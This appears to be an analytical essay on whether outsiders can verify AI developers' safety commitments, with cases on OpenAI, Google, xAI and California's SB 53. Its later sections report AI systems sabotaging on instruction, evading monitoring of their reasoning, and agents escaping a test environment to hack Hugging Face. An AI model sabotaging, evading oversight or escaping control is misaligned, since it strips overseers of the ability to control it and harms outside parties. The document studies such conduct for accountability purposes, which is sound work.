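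### Actions and deliverables in commercial contracts

Companies that contract with each other also have to choose between requiring actions and requiring results. Ryall and Sampson (2015), in *Contract structure for joint production*, model two firms working on a joint project under a contract that specifies either what each must do or what each must deliver. In the model, if one firm breaks the contract and its partner ends up worse off than it expected, a court makes the firm that broke the contract pay compensation.

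When each firm knows exactly how its partner's actions affect the results, a contract that requires the right actions always produces the most valuable project. A contract that requires deliverables sometimes doesn't, because a firm may choose an action that benefits itself at the project's expense but is still likely enough to produce the deliverable.

The advantage of specifying actions disappears when the firms are unsure of each other's abilities, because neither knows which actions to require. Specifying the result and letting the partner work out how to achieve it can then be better. Deliverables also help when the firms cannot even put probabilities on the results of their partner's actions. The prospect of compensation then acts as a kind of insurance, and may persuade them to start a project they would otherwise have refused.

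Nobody is very sure which tests and safeguards will make advanced AI safe, so this reasoning seems to favour asking developers for outcomes. But Ryall and Sampson assume that a court can verify both actions and deliverables, and they ignore limits on what a firm can be made to pay. A court cannot easily verify that the risk of catastrophe stayed low, and no company could compensate everyone harmed by a large enough catastrophe.

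Their work also casts doubt on the idea that the choice between the two kinds of promise depends only on how easily actions can be observed. In earlier research on technology alliances, some contracts required specific actions while others, for similar projects, required only deliverables. The actions should have been about equally easy to observe in both cases, so Ryall and Sampson looked for an explanation in what the firms knew about each other. But commercial partners negotiate their terms, while a developer writing its own safety framework has no partner who can insist on the more useful kind of promise.

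### What developers have written

The frameworks offer a rough test of whether developers favour promises about process. In the 2026 version of their study, Stelling and colleagues divide their 65 weighted criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who oversees them. They score each criterion from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment, and give "we will" a higher score than "we may consider".

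Overall scores range from 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The benchmark is deliberately demanding. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 per cent.

The scores rate specific versions of the companies' safety frameworks, not the companies' conduct. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, not version 3, which Anthropic released in February 2026. They also scored xAI's framework of August 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

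Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. Developers did much better on go/no-go protocols, which set out who decides whether a model may proceed and on what basis. Nine of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent, and six of those scored 75 per cent. Developers therefore seem to prefer promises about process, such as go/no-go protocols, to promises about outcomes, which are based on a risk tolerance.

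Other results do not fit that explanation. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0 per cent, and seven developers scored 0 per cent on internal audit. No developer scored above 10 per cent on procedures for finding previously unknown risks. These are all processes, so a developer that preferred to promise processes would have promised them too. One difference is that a go/no-go protocol can leave the company's leaders free to decide, whereas a risk officer or an auditor might constrain them.

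Developers also give more detail about how they will make decisions than about what they will decide. No developer scored above 50 per cent for having a clear policy to halt development when safeguards fall short, and eight scored 25 per cent or less. In the relevant clause, xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". This supports the earlier prediction that developers would be vaguest about promises to halt or delay. The missing risk officers support it less well, because employing one costs far less than holding back a model.

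Stelling and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low scores on risk tolerance. Developers can copy governance arrangements from banks and airlines, but the methods needed to set a tolerance for AI risks may not exist yet. That could excuse a developer for not stating a tolerance, but it does not explain why so few have promised internal audits, which other industries have long used.

The frameworks also differ in how fully they describe security and safeguards against misuse. Amazon scored 74 per cent for its measures against model theft, partly because it named specific encryption standards. No developer scored above 40 per cent for its safeguards against misuse of a released model. Outsiders can test those safeguards by attacking them, but they cannot inspect the company's servers, so the most detailed promises are about security measures that outsiders can barely see. A developer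 trying to avoid scrutiny might well write its framework this way, but an honest one might too, because security teams have established standards to draw on, as Stelling and colleagues point out.

High scores would not rule out means-ends decoupling either. A framework earns points for describing a procedure, whether or not the procedure is well designed. A developer could score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

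### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

A precise number can make a promise look easier to check than it is. On 5 July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over the next four years. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models.

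OpenAI also stated an outcome, solving the core technical problems within four years, but it called this a goal and said that success was not guaranteed. It committed only to supplying a resource that it controlled. Outsiders could still check the goal more easily than the pledge. A footnote explained that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved. Researchers in that community would know whether they were convinced, but they could not see how OpenAI used its chips.

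The 20 per cent referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not to compute it acquired later. Spread over four years, the pledge averaged 5 per cent of that amount a year. If OpenAI had four times as much compute available in some later year, the average annual contribution would be only 1.25 per cent of that year's total. Many people who heard "20 per cent" probably imagined a much larger contribution.

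By May 2024 Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited about six unnamed people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent of the compute secured by July 2023. These sources also said that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and that its leadership routinely refused the team's requests for more compute between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

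Even if these accounts are accurate, they do not show that OpenAI broke its pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that the company never told the team how it would calculate the 20 per cent. The pledge might have meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or just 1 to 2 per cent a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On that last reading, OpenAI could give the team very little for ten months without breaking its pledge, and nobody could prove a breach until July 2027.

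The announcement also left it unclear which teams' work counted toward the commitment. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on the problem but expected many other teams to contribute. A complete record of the compute given to the Superalignment team would therefore not have been enough to determine whether OpenAI kept the commitment.

In July 2024 five senators wrote to ask OpenAI whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to AI safety research, and what steps it was taking (US Senate, 2024). If it did not plan to, they asked what percentage it was dedicating. Their wording was broader than the original commitment, which covered only compute secured by July 2023 and was for research on controlling superintelligent systems.

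OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It also said it had always intended the commitment to cover safety work across the company. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could answer yes without giving the percentage.

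The broader description of the pledge matters because OpenAI was already working on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, and its 2023 announcement described the new team's research as additional to that work. If the existing work also counts towards the 20 per cent, OpenAI could keep its promise partly by continuing what it would have done anyway.

An outsider checking the pledge would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which projects counted, how much they had used and when the rest was due. The announcement included none of this information. Employees knew some of it, but Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares if they spoke openly. OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements that let it take back their vested equity if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that he had not known about this provision and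 that OpenAI had never used it. In its reply to the senators, the company promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual.

OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for leaving the pledge so open-ended. It could not know in 2023 how much compute the research would need, or when, and a fixed schedule might have wasted scarce chips. But even without a schedule, it could have published the total compute it had secured by July 2023 and reported each year how much of the promised fifth it had used, which would have given the senators a figure to ask about.

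## Checks inside the company and checks outsiders can see

A developer that promises to test a model normally chooses when to test it and who is present. A *checkpoint* is a moment at which someone must assess a model before its development or release may proceed. A checkpoint is internal if only the developer sees it, and external if an outsider sees it or takes part. If a developer tests a model's knowledge of biology in March and tells nobody, the checkpoint is internal. Publishing the score on release day, or letting a government institute run the test, would make it external.

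### From training to later updates

Outsiders can see some stages of a model's life much better than others.

| Stage | What happens | What an outsider can see without help |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model and may test unfinished versions | Almost nothing |
| Internal use | Staff use the model, for example to write code | Almost nothing, unless the company or an employee talks |
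| Limited preview | Selected customers use the model | That the preview exists, if the developer announces it; invited users can also try the model |
| Public release | Anyone can use the model | The release date, the model's behaviour and whether a safety report is available |
| Later updates | The developer changes the model or its safeguards | New version names and sometimes changed behaviour, but not whether the developer repeated its tests |

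Public release is the easiest checkpoint for outsiders to watch, but it comes too late for some dangers. A thief can steal a model's weights before release, and a model can evade its developer's controls while only staff are using it.

Most frameworks give some indication of when testing will happen. METR found such provisions in nine of the twelve it examined in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues applied a stricter standard, looking for a regular schedule, and gave seven of the twelve developers 10 per cent or less. Anthropic scored 100 per cent because its 2025 framework based the frequency of testing on both elapsed time and growth in the computing power used, so a test could fall due long before release. Outsiders would have struggled to use this schedule because they cannot see when a model reaches the computing threshold.

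### How a definition moves the checkpoint

Suppose a developer promises to publish test results when it deploys a model. If "deploy" means letting the public use the model, the results are due on the first day of public access. If it means declaring the model finished, the developer can offer the public a "preview" for months before the results are due. Outsiders could check either version of the promise, because both events happen in public. But under the later deadline, millions of people might use the model before the results are published.

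Other wording, such as OpenAI's "major deployments", makes it unclear whether the promise applies. Whether a model counts as a "frontier model" depends on how it compares with other models, and that can change within weeks.

The White House commitments of 2023 called for reports on significant public releases, but only for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That definition excludes a model that only equals the best existing one, even if it is just as dangerous.

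### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without publishing any information about its safety tests. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Google had accepted the White House commitments and was calling the model state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks, which made it hard to argue that the model was behind the industry frontier.

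On 2 April, a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. She said Google released such models in a limited way to collect feedback, and would publish a model card at the production launch. But TIME reported that a few days earlier Google had made the model available to everyone on its free service, which had hundreds of millions of users.

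Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model, which it was by then calling a "preview". The card gives benchmark scores for the experimental version of 25 March, so Google evidently considered the two versions close enough to share results. It lists tests for dangerous capabilities among the evaluations Google had carried out, but doesn't give their results or mention testers from outside the company.

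According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, worried that this might leave out specialised versions of a model, such as one adapted for cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

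On 28 April Google expanded the card to 17 pages. The new version included results on hacking and other dangerous abilities, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Google then told TIME that the testers had included three firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute received the model only after its public release.

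Whether Google broke a promise depends on which one. The White House commitment covers "public releases" and makes no exception for experimental ones, so Google still had to report on a release it labeled experimental. But the commitment sets no deadline, and Google could say that a report three weeks late still met it. The Seoul commitments required Google to assess risks before deployment and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Google says it did its own tests in time, and the "as appropriate" wording allows for no outside tests.

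The campaign group PauseAI, which organised the letter, drew a similar distinction in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. It accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, but of explicitly violating its promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part. The second charge is stronger, because reporters asked Google in April whether government institutes had tested the model and Google did not answer until August. Google maintains that it kept all its commitments, and a critic would struggle to prove otherwise because this promise has no deadline either.

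Outsiders could also learn very little about the tests from the delay. Bankston suggested that Google might have released the model before it finished testing, or might have finished and decided to hold back the results until the full release. Unfinished testing would be much worse, but in either case the public would have known only that the report was missing.

*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the parliamentarians asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a set timeline, and to name its outside testers and say when they tested. These terms would have prevented most of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

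### GPT-4.1 and the edge of the frontier

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, two days before Google published its card. At first it offered the model only to developers, for use in their own programs. GPT-4.1 scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, although the public could not use those two until 16 April.

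This explanation fits the White House wording better than Google's did, because a model less capable than its own maker's best models is probably not ahead of the whole industry. But a model's rank is a poor guide to whether it needs a report. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI had found that GPT-4o posed some risks, though not enough to block its release. A more capable model might have posed enough risk to block release, and outsiders could not tell without a report.

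Some test results became public when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, lower than o3, and 0.96 on jailbreak prompts collected from people. These scores measure how well the model refuses harmful requests, not how much harm it could do if it complied.

OpenAI has also published a safety report late. It released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in February 2025, and published the safety report 22 days later. This delay was as long as Google's but attracted much less criticism.

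### Release dates and reports in 2026

Short delays in publishing model cards matter more now because developers release models faster. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September 2026, three weeks after Gemini 3.7 Flash. It was the fourth of these smaller, cheaper models in 106 days (Shao, 2026, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*). If Google took 22 days to publish the card for a model on that schedule, the next model would already be out.

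Google now keeps its model cards in a public index, which makes a missing one easier to notice. But the "experimental" category remains. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* states in a footnote that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". For many models, the index gives the date Google last updated the card, which may be long after the card first appeared. Outsiders need an archived copy to see what a card contained on release day, and PauseAI used such copies to trace the changes to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

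California's law has probably changed the incentives more than the index has. It makes summaries of risk assessments due by the time of release, so a large developer there can no longer defend a late summary by saying it had no deadline.

### Models that only the company uses

A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and summarises its framework for European regulators. Its processes apply to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to those deployed internally. Those cases concern the risk that a model will get around its developer's oversight mechanisms.

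Stelling and colleagues note that California's law requires frameworks to cover internal deployments. But outsiders would struggle to show that OpenAI had wrongly left out an internal model, because they don't know which models its staff use or for what.

OpenAI also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which goes further. If a model reaches the "Critical" capability threshold, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. At the lower "High" threshold, it promises security controls during development but requires the other safeguards only before deployment. Thousands of employees could therefore use a "High" model without those other safeguards if OpenAI doesn't count internal use as deployment.

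The frameworks that other developers had in force in 2025 treat unreleased models in different ways:

- Anthropic's testing schedule did not depend on a release. The company also promised to notify a relevant authority if a model needed stronger protections than its existing standard.
- Meta promised to stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not reduce the risk. It promised to stress-test safeguards only for models it was not considering releasing, almost the reverse of OpenAI's emphasis.
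- G42 promised internal reports on its models' capabilities at least every six months, for its own governance board and executives.

In a framework it has since replaced, Anthropic promised to notify an authority, which would have let a government, but not the public, learn about an unreleased model. The Meta and G42 promises rely on checkpoints that only each company sees.

### Terms for outside testers

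A developer can have an outsider test its model, but how much the public learns depends on the terms of the test. The developer controls the tester's access to the model, how much time the tester has and often whether the tester can publish the results.

Most frameworks let the developer decide what access outside reviewers get. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on their safeguards against misuse, and neither committed to one. OpenAI said it would work with outside testers if it thought this necessary and if "high quality third-party testing is available". Only xAI specified the level of access reviewers would get. The level matters because a tester who can use only the finished product, with its safeguards switched on, can't find out what the model would do for someone who had stolen the weights.

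A tester who gets the model late cannot influence the decision to release it, as happened with the UK institute and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Too little time also makes a reassuring result less convincing, because testers often need many attempts to discover what a model can do.

None of the twelve developers' frameworks in the SaferAI study promised to let outside testers write their reports independently and publish them without interference, so all scored 0 per cent on this measure. This does not show that any developer has suppressed a report, and individual contracts may give testers more freedom than the frameworks do. Anthropic and OpenAI have also issued new documents since the study, so the result may be out of date.

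A developer's right to block a report does the most damage when outsiders don't know that a test took place. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and outside testers recognise 80 per cent of the dangerous models and never mistake a safe one for a dangerous one. The developer publishes every favourable report and blocks the others. If outsiders know that a tester examined a model and no report appears, they can conclude that the model is dangerous. But if testers examine only half of all models, and outsiders don't know which half, a missing report raises the probability of danger only from 20 per cent to 31 per cent.

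The parliamentarians' request for testers' names and dates would therefore help even if Google kept control over the reports. Journalists could also contact the testers if they knew their names. According to the AI Agent Index, a database of AI products hosted by MIT, Google mentions "external raters" who try to find problems in its Gemini app but does not name them.

### Good reasons for keeping checks inside

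Developers have good reasons to do much of their testing themselves, but most of these reasons do not justify hiding the results. One reason is to protect the model's weights. A developer that loses control of them cannot get them back, so it should be careful about who has access. But many tests only involve sending the model prompts and reading its answers. Outsiders can do this while the weights stay on the company's computers, and publishing the scores does not help anyone steal the model.

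Speed can explain why a company doesn't wait for outside testers, especially when a competitor is about to release a similar model. It is a weaker excuse for withholding the results of tests the company has already finished. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. Writing up those results takes some work, but Google publicised the model's benchmark performance at launch.

Some findings are too hazardous to publish in full. If a tester gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, publishing the prompts and answers would help attackers. The developer can usually withhold those details and still disclose that the model crossed a threshold. It may need to delay even that disclosure if it has found a weakness in its safeguards and not yet fixed it. Under the Seoul commitments, companies may withhold information that would increase risk or reveal disproportionately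 sensitive commercial information, but they should share the fuller details with their home governments.

Test questions may also need to be kept secret. Google withholds some of its safety test prompts from the team developing the model, so that the team cannot tune the model to them. Publishing the prompts would defeat this purpose, but Google can still publish the scores.

A company's own staff often know best how to get the most out of a new model, which is a reason to involve them in testing but not to keep their findings secret. Nuclear weapons are a harder case because, as OpenAI points out, nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. A government laboratory may therefore be the only competent tester, and even its overall verdict may have to stay secret.

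## When the developer judges its own compliance

Even when outsiders take part in a test, the developer usually decides whether the results show that it has kept its commitment. Under this arrangement, called *self-assessed compliance*, the developer interprets the promise, holds the evidence and declares the result. In an ordinary contract dispute, a court would interpret the terms, order each side to hand over evidence and rule on who had won.

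### How each power can block an outsider

Any one of the three can stop outsiders from establishing a breach. In xAI's case, interpretation alone put a breach in doubt, even though the promise included a number. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, writes that xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as a coding agent. She may be right, but nobody outside xAI had the authority to decide which models the promise covered.

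Even when everyone agrees on what a promise means, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has broken it if the developer controls the evidence, such as test logs kept on its own computers.

It matters who declares the result because a developer's own verdict carries little information. Suppose outsiders think there is an 80 per cent chance that a developer kept a promise. Suppose also that the developer would always claim compliance if it had kept the promise, and would claim it 95 per cent of the time if it had not. The claim should then raise the outsiders' estimate only to about 81 per cent. California's ban on misleading statements about compliance makes a false claim riskier, but its good-faith exception may protect a company that sincerely believes a convenient interpretation of its promise.

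### The "holistic judgment" clause

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes how the company decides whether a model has reached a new tier of risk. Before deployment, OpenAI runs proxy tests for dangerous abilities, and it sets in advance the scores that would suggest the model may have crossed a threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. OpenAI writes that the final determination "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

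It is hard to think of a public fact that could show that such a judgement breached the commitment. A high test score would not be enough, because the scores only inform the decision. Nor would a later accident, since the evidence available before release might have been reassuring. If independent experts reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, OpenAI could reply that experts disagree.

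Some private facts would show a breach. Internal records might show that nobody made the judgement before release, or that OpenAI chose its "pre-determined" scores after seeing the results. An email might show that the people responsible believed the model had crossed the threshold but recorded the opposite. If staff kept a worrying result from the decision-makers, OpenAI could hardly claim to have considered the totality of the evidence. OpenAI can therefore breach the clause, but the breach would lie in how it reached its judgement, and the proof would be in its own files.

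The clause also lets the developer decide how to weigh the evidence after seeing it. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and there are five reasonable ways to weigh the evidence, each with a 30 per cent chance of wrongly putting the model below the threshold. A developer that commits to one method in advance gets the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a developer that tries all five has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one that clears the model. Real methods would share much of their data, so the true figure would be lower. But outsiders would see only the method the developer chose, and that method would look reasonable.

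Discretion can also make findings stricter. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A mechanical rule based on test scores might have placed some of those models below the threshold.

The framework gives OpenAI similar freedom once it has made a finding. It lists no particular safeguards for any tier. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations, and promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". OpenAI also documents why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might undermine that justification. Outsiders could use a list of those conditions, but OpenAI does not specifically promise to publish it. The company relies on its own legal and compliance reviews to check that it follows the framework.

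According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has accused several developers of breaking their promises, Anthropic and Google have kept discretion at other points. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If so, outsiders could establish that a model had reached the highest tier but not that Anthropic had failed to apply a required safeguard. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not meet the policy's safety thresholds.

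Google has discretion over when its Frontier Safety Framework requires new evaluations. The framework calls for them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. That looks like a material increase that anyone could see.

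Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on that new model. Even if she is right, Google may have kept its promise, because the clause she quotes requires evaluations and does not mention publishing them. Outsiders who saw the update that triggered the clause therefore could not see whether Google had run the evaluations it required.

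### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a rating that means roughly that the model could remove bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyberattacks. A table in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of such a model. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or hiding what it can do.

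The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but conceded that its own wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report published with the model, OpenAI said it needed the safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

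The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table's column on risks. OpenAI warns there that a model that has long-range autonomy and could also bypass its technical controls might compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. The next column, which lists the required safeguards, does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. The warning about autonomy is the only part in that row that concerns a model escaping OpenAI's control, so the misalignment safeguards presumably address that risk. If the risk arises only in autonomous models, a less autonomous model may not need the safeguards.

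But the safeguards column does state other conditions. It requires safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could easily have added autonomy to the second condition. A separate entry on long-range autonomy is ambiguous. Under "potential response", it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capabilities in any tracked category, which could mean every such model or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

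The Midas Project's reading follows the wording more closely. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the documents ambiguous, and Gallagher cites two other commentators who agreed. Still, the table is worded loosely enough that a court might take OpenAI's argument seriously.

Even if the critics had won the argument about wording, they would still have had to show that OpenAI's staff used the model on a large scale and that its safeguards fell short. Gallagher says the safety report acknowledged that the safeguards might not appear to meet the required standard, which helps with the second point. On OpenAI's reading, critics would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. The company relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory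 Group, a committee of company leaders.

The published test results are mixed. OpenAI found that in simulated attacks the model made steady progress through operations with many steps, "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". But improved autonomy may still fall short of the level that matters. Irregular, an outside security company, gave the model a set of exercises in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of them.

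Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the model scored near-perfectly on its sabotage tasks. It warned that the improvement might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. OpenAI's defence is such an argument. However, Apollo used short tasks and explicitly told the model to commit sabotage, so the results are weak evidence of long-range autonomy.

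The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right, because OpenAI explained the condition in the same report that announced the High rating, when it already knew which model the explanation would exempt. Outsiders cannot easily tell a clarification made at that point from an exception. OpenAI could have amended the clause beforehand, but it would then have had to admit that it was changing the rule.

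In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place. The attack involved experimental models, so it cannot show whether OpenAI broke its promise over GPT-5.3-Codex in February.

### The missing risk tiers

By then OpenAI also had its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But when it published this framework, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

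In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It released a system card, its version of a model card, for each, but rated the models under its Preparedness Framework instead.

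Whether this was a breach depends on what OpenAI promised to do with the tiers. In its framework, OpenAI says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when a model launches. It never promises to publish the tier itself. Read literally, the framework allows OpenAI to keep the tiers internal, and to go without them where using them is not appropriate or practicable.

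For some categories, the missing labels make little difference. The descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely match those of "High" and "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model High in both areas, so a reader can infer Tier 2. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, which corresponds to Tier 3. The framework describes no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI had none to assign.

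The complaint is strongest on loss of control. The new framework describes three tiers for this risk, but the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of it. That framework's category for AI self-improvement covers only part of the risk. If OpenAI published no details of a loss-of-control assessment, it broke its promise even when the promise is read literally.

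OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence. The change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions tests of the model's alignment and the limits of the company's monitoring. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In tests where the model was supposed to try to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

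Tier 2 for loss of control describes a model that can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". Evading detection sometimes may not count as doing so reliably, and OpenAI gave outsiders no finding on whether the model met that standard. The company could argue that these test results are the "details" it promised. Critics could reply that results without a conclusion are not an assessment of risk. OpenAI could also note that its framework calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". But if it reached a conclusion about catastrophic risk and left it out of the summary that California requires, it may have broken the law's reporting rule, whatever its framework promised.

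OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach. It did not say in these statements whether it had assigned tiers without publishing them. If it had, it could say that it followed its process; otherwise, it would have to argue that assigning them was not "appropriate and practicable".

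| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Missing risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed wording | Whether the safeguards are required only for a model with long-range autonomy | Whether publishing "details" includes giving a tier |
| What outsiders can check | OpenAI's High rating and its published test results | Whether the three system cards contain tiers |
| What only OpenAI can establish | How widely staff used the model, and how strong the safeguards were | Whether it assigned tiers, and which ones |

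Better wording would make the second dispute much easier to settle. If OpenAI had promised to publish a tier in each category for every model, anyone could have established a breach by reading three system cards. Better wording would have helped less with GPT-5.3-Codex. Even if the clause had said plainly that autonomy did not matter, outsiders would still have needed evidence about safeguards inside the company.

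### The attorney general's response

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, so his office is the obvious place to seek a verdict that OpenAI does not control. In February the office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed. As of December 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta appeared to have taken no public action on either of the Midas Project's complaints.

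He did act on the Hugging Face attack. His office opened a formal investigation, served a subpoena at the end of September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* lists two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, with no separate claim under SB 53. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant per violation, along with profits and court-ordered changes to the company's practices.

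California Attorney General Bonta alleges in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, among other things, that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but did not follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on this allegation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

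The complaint also suggests that controlling the evidence can protect a company even from an official with subpoena power. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. The company says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

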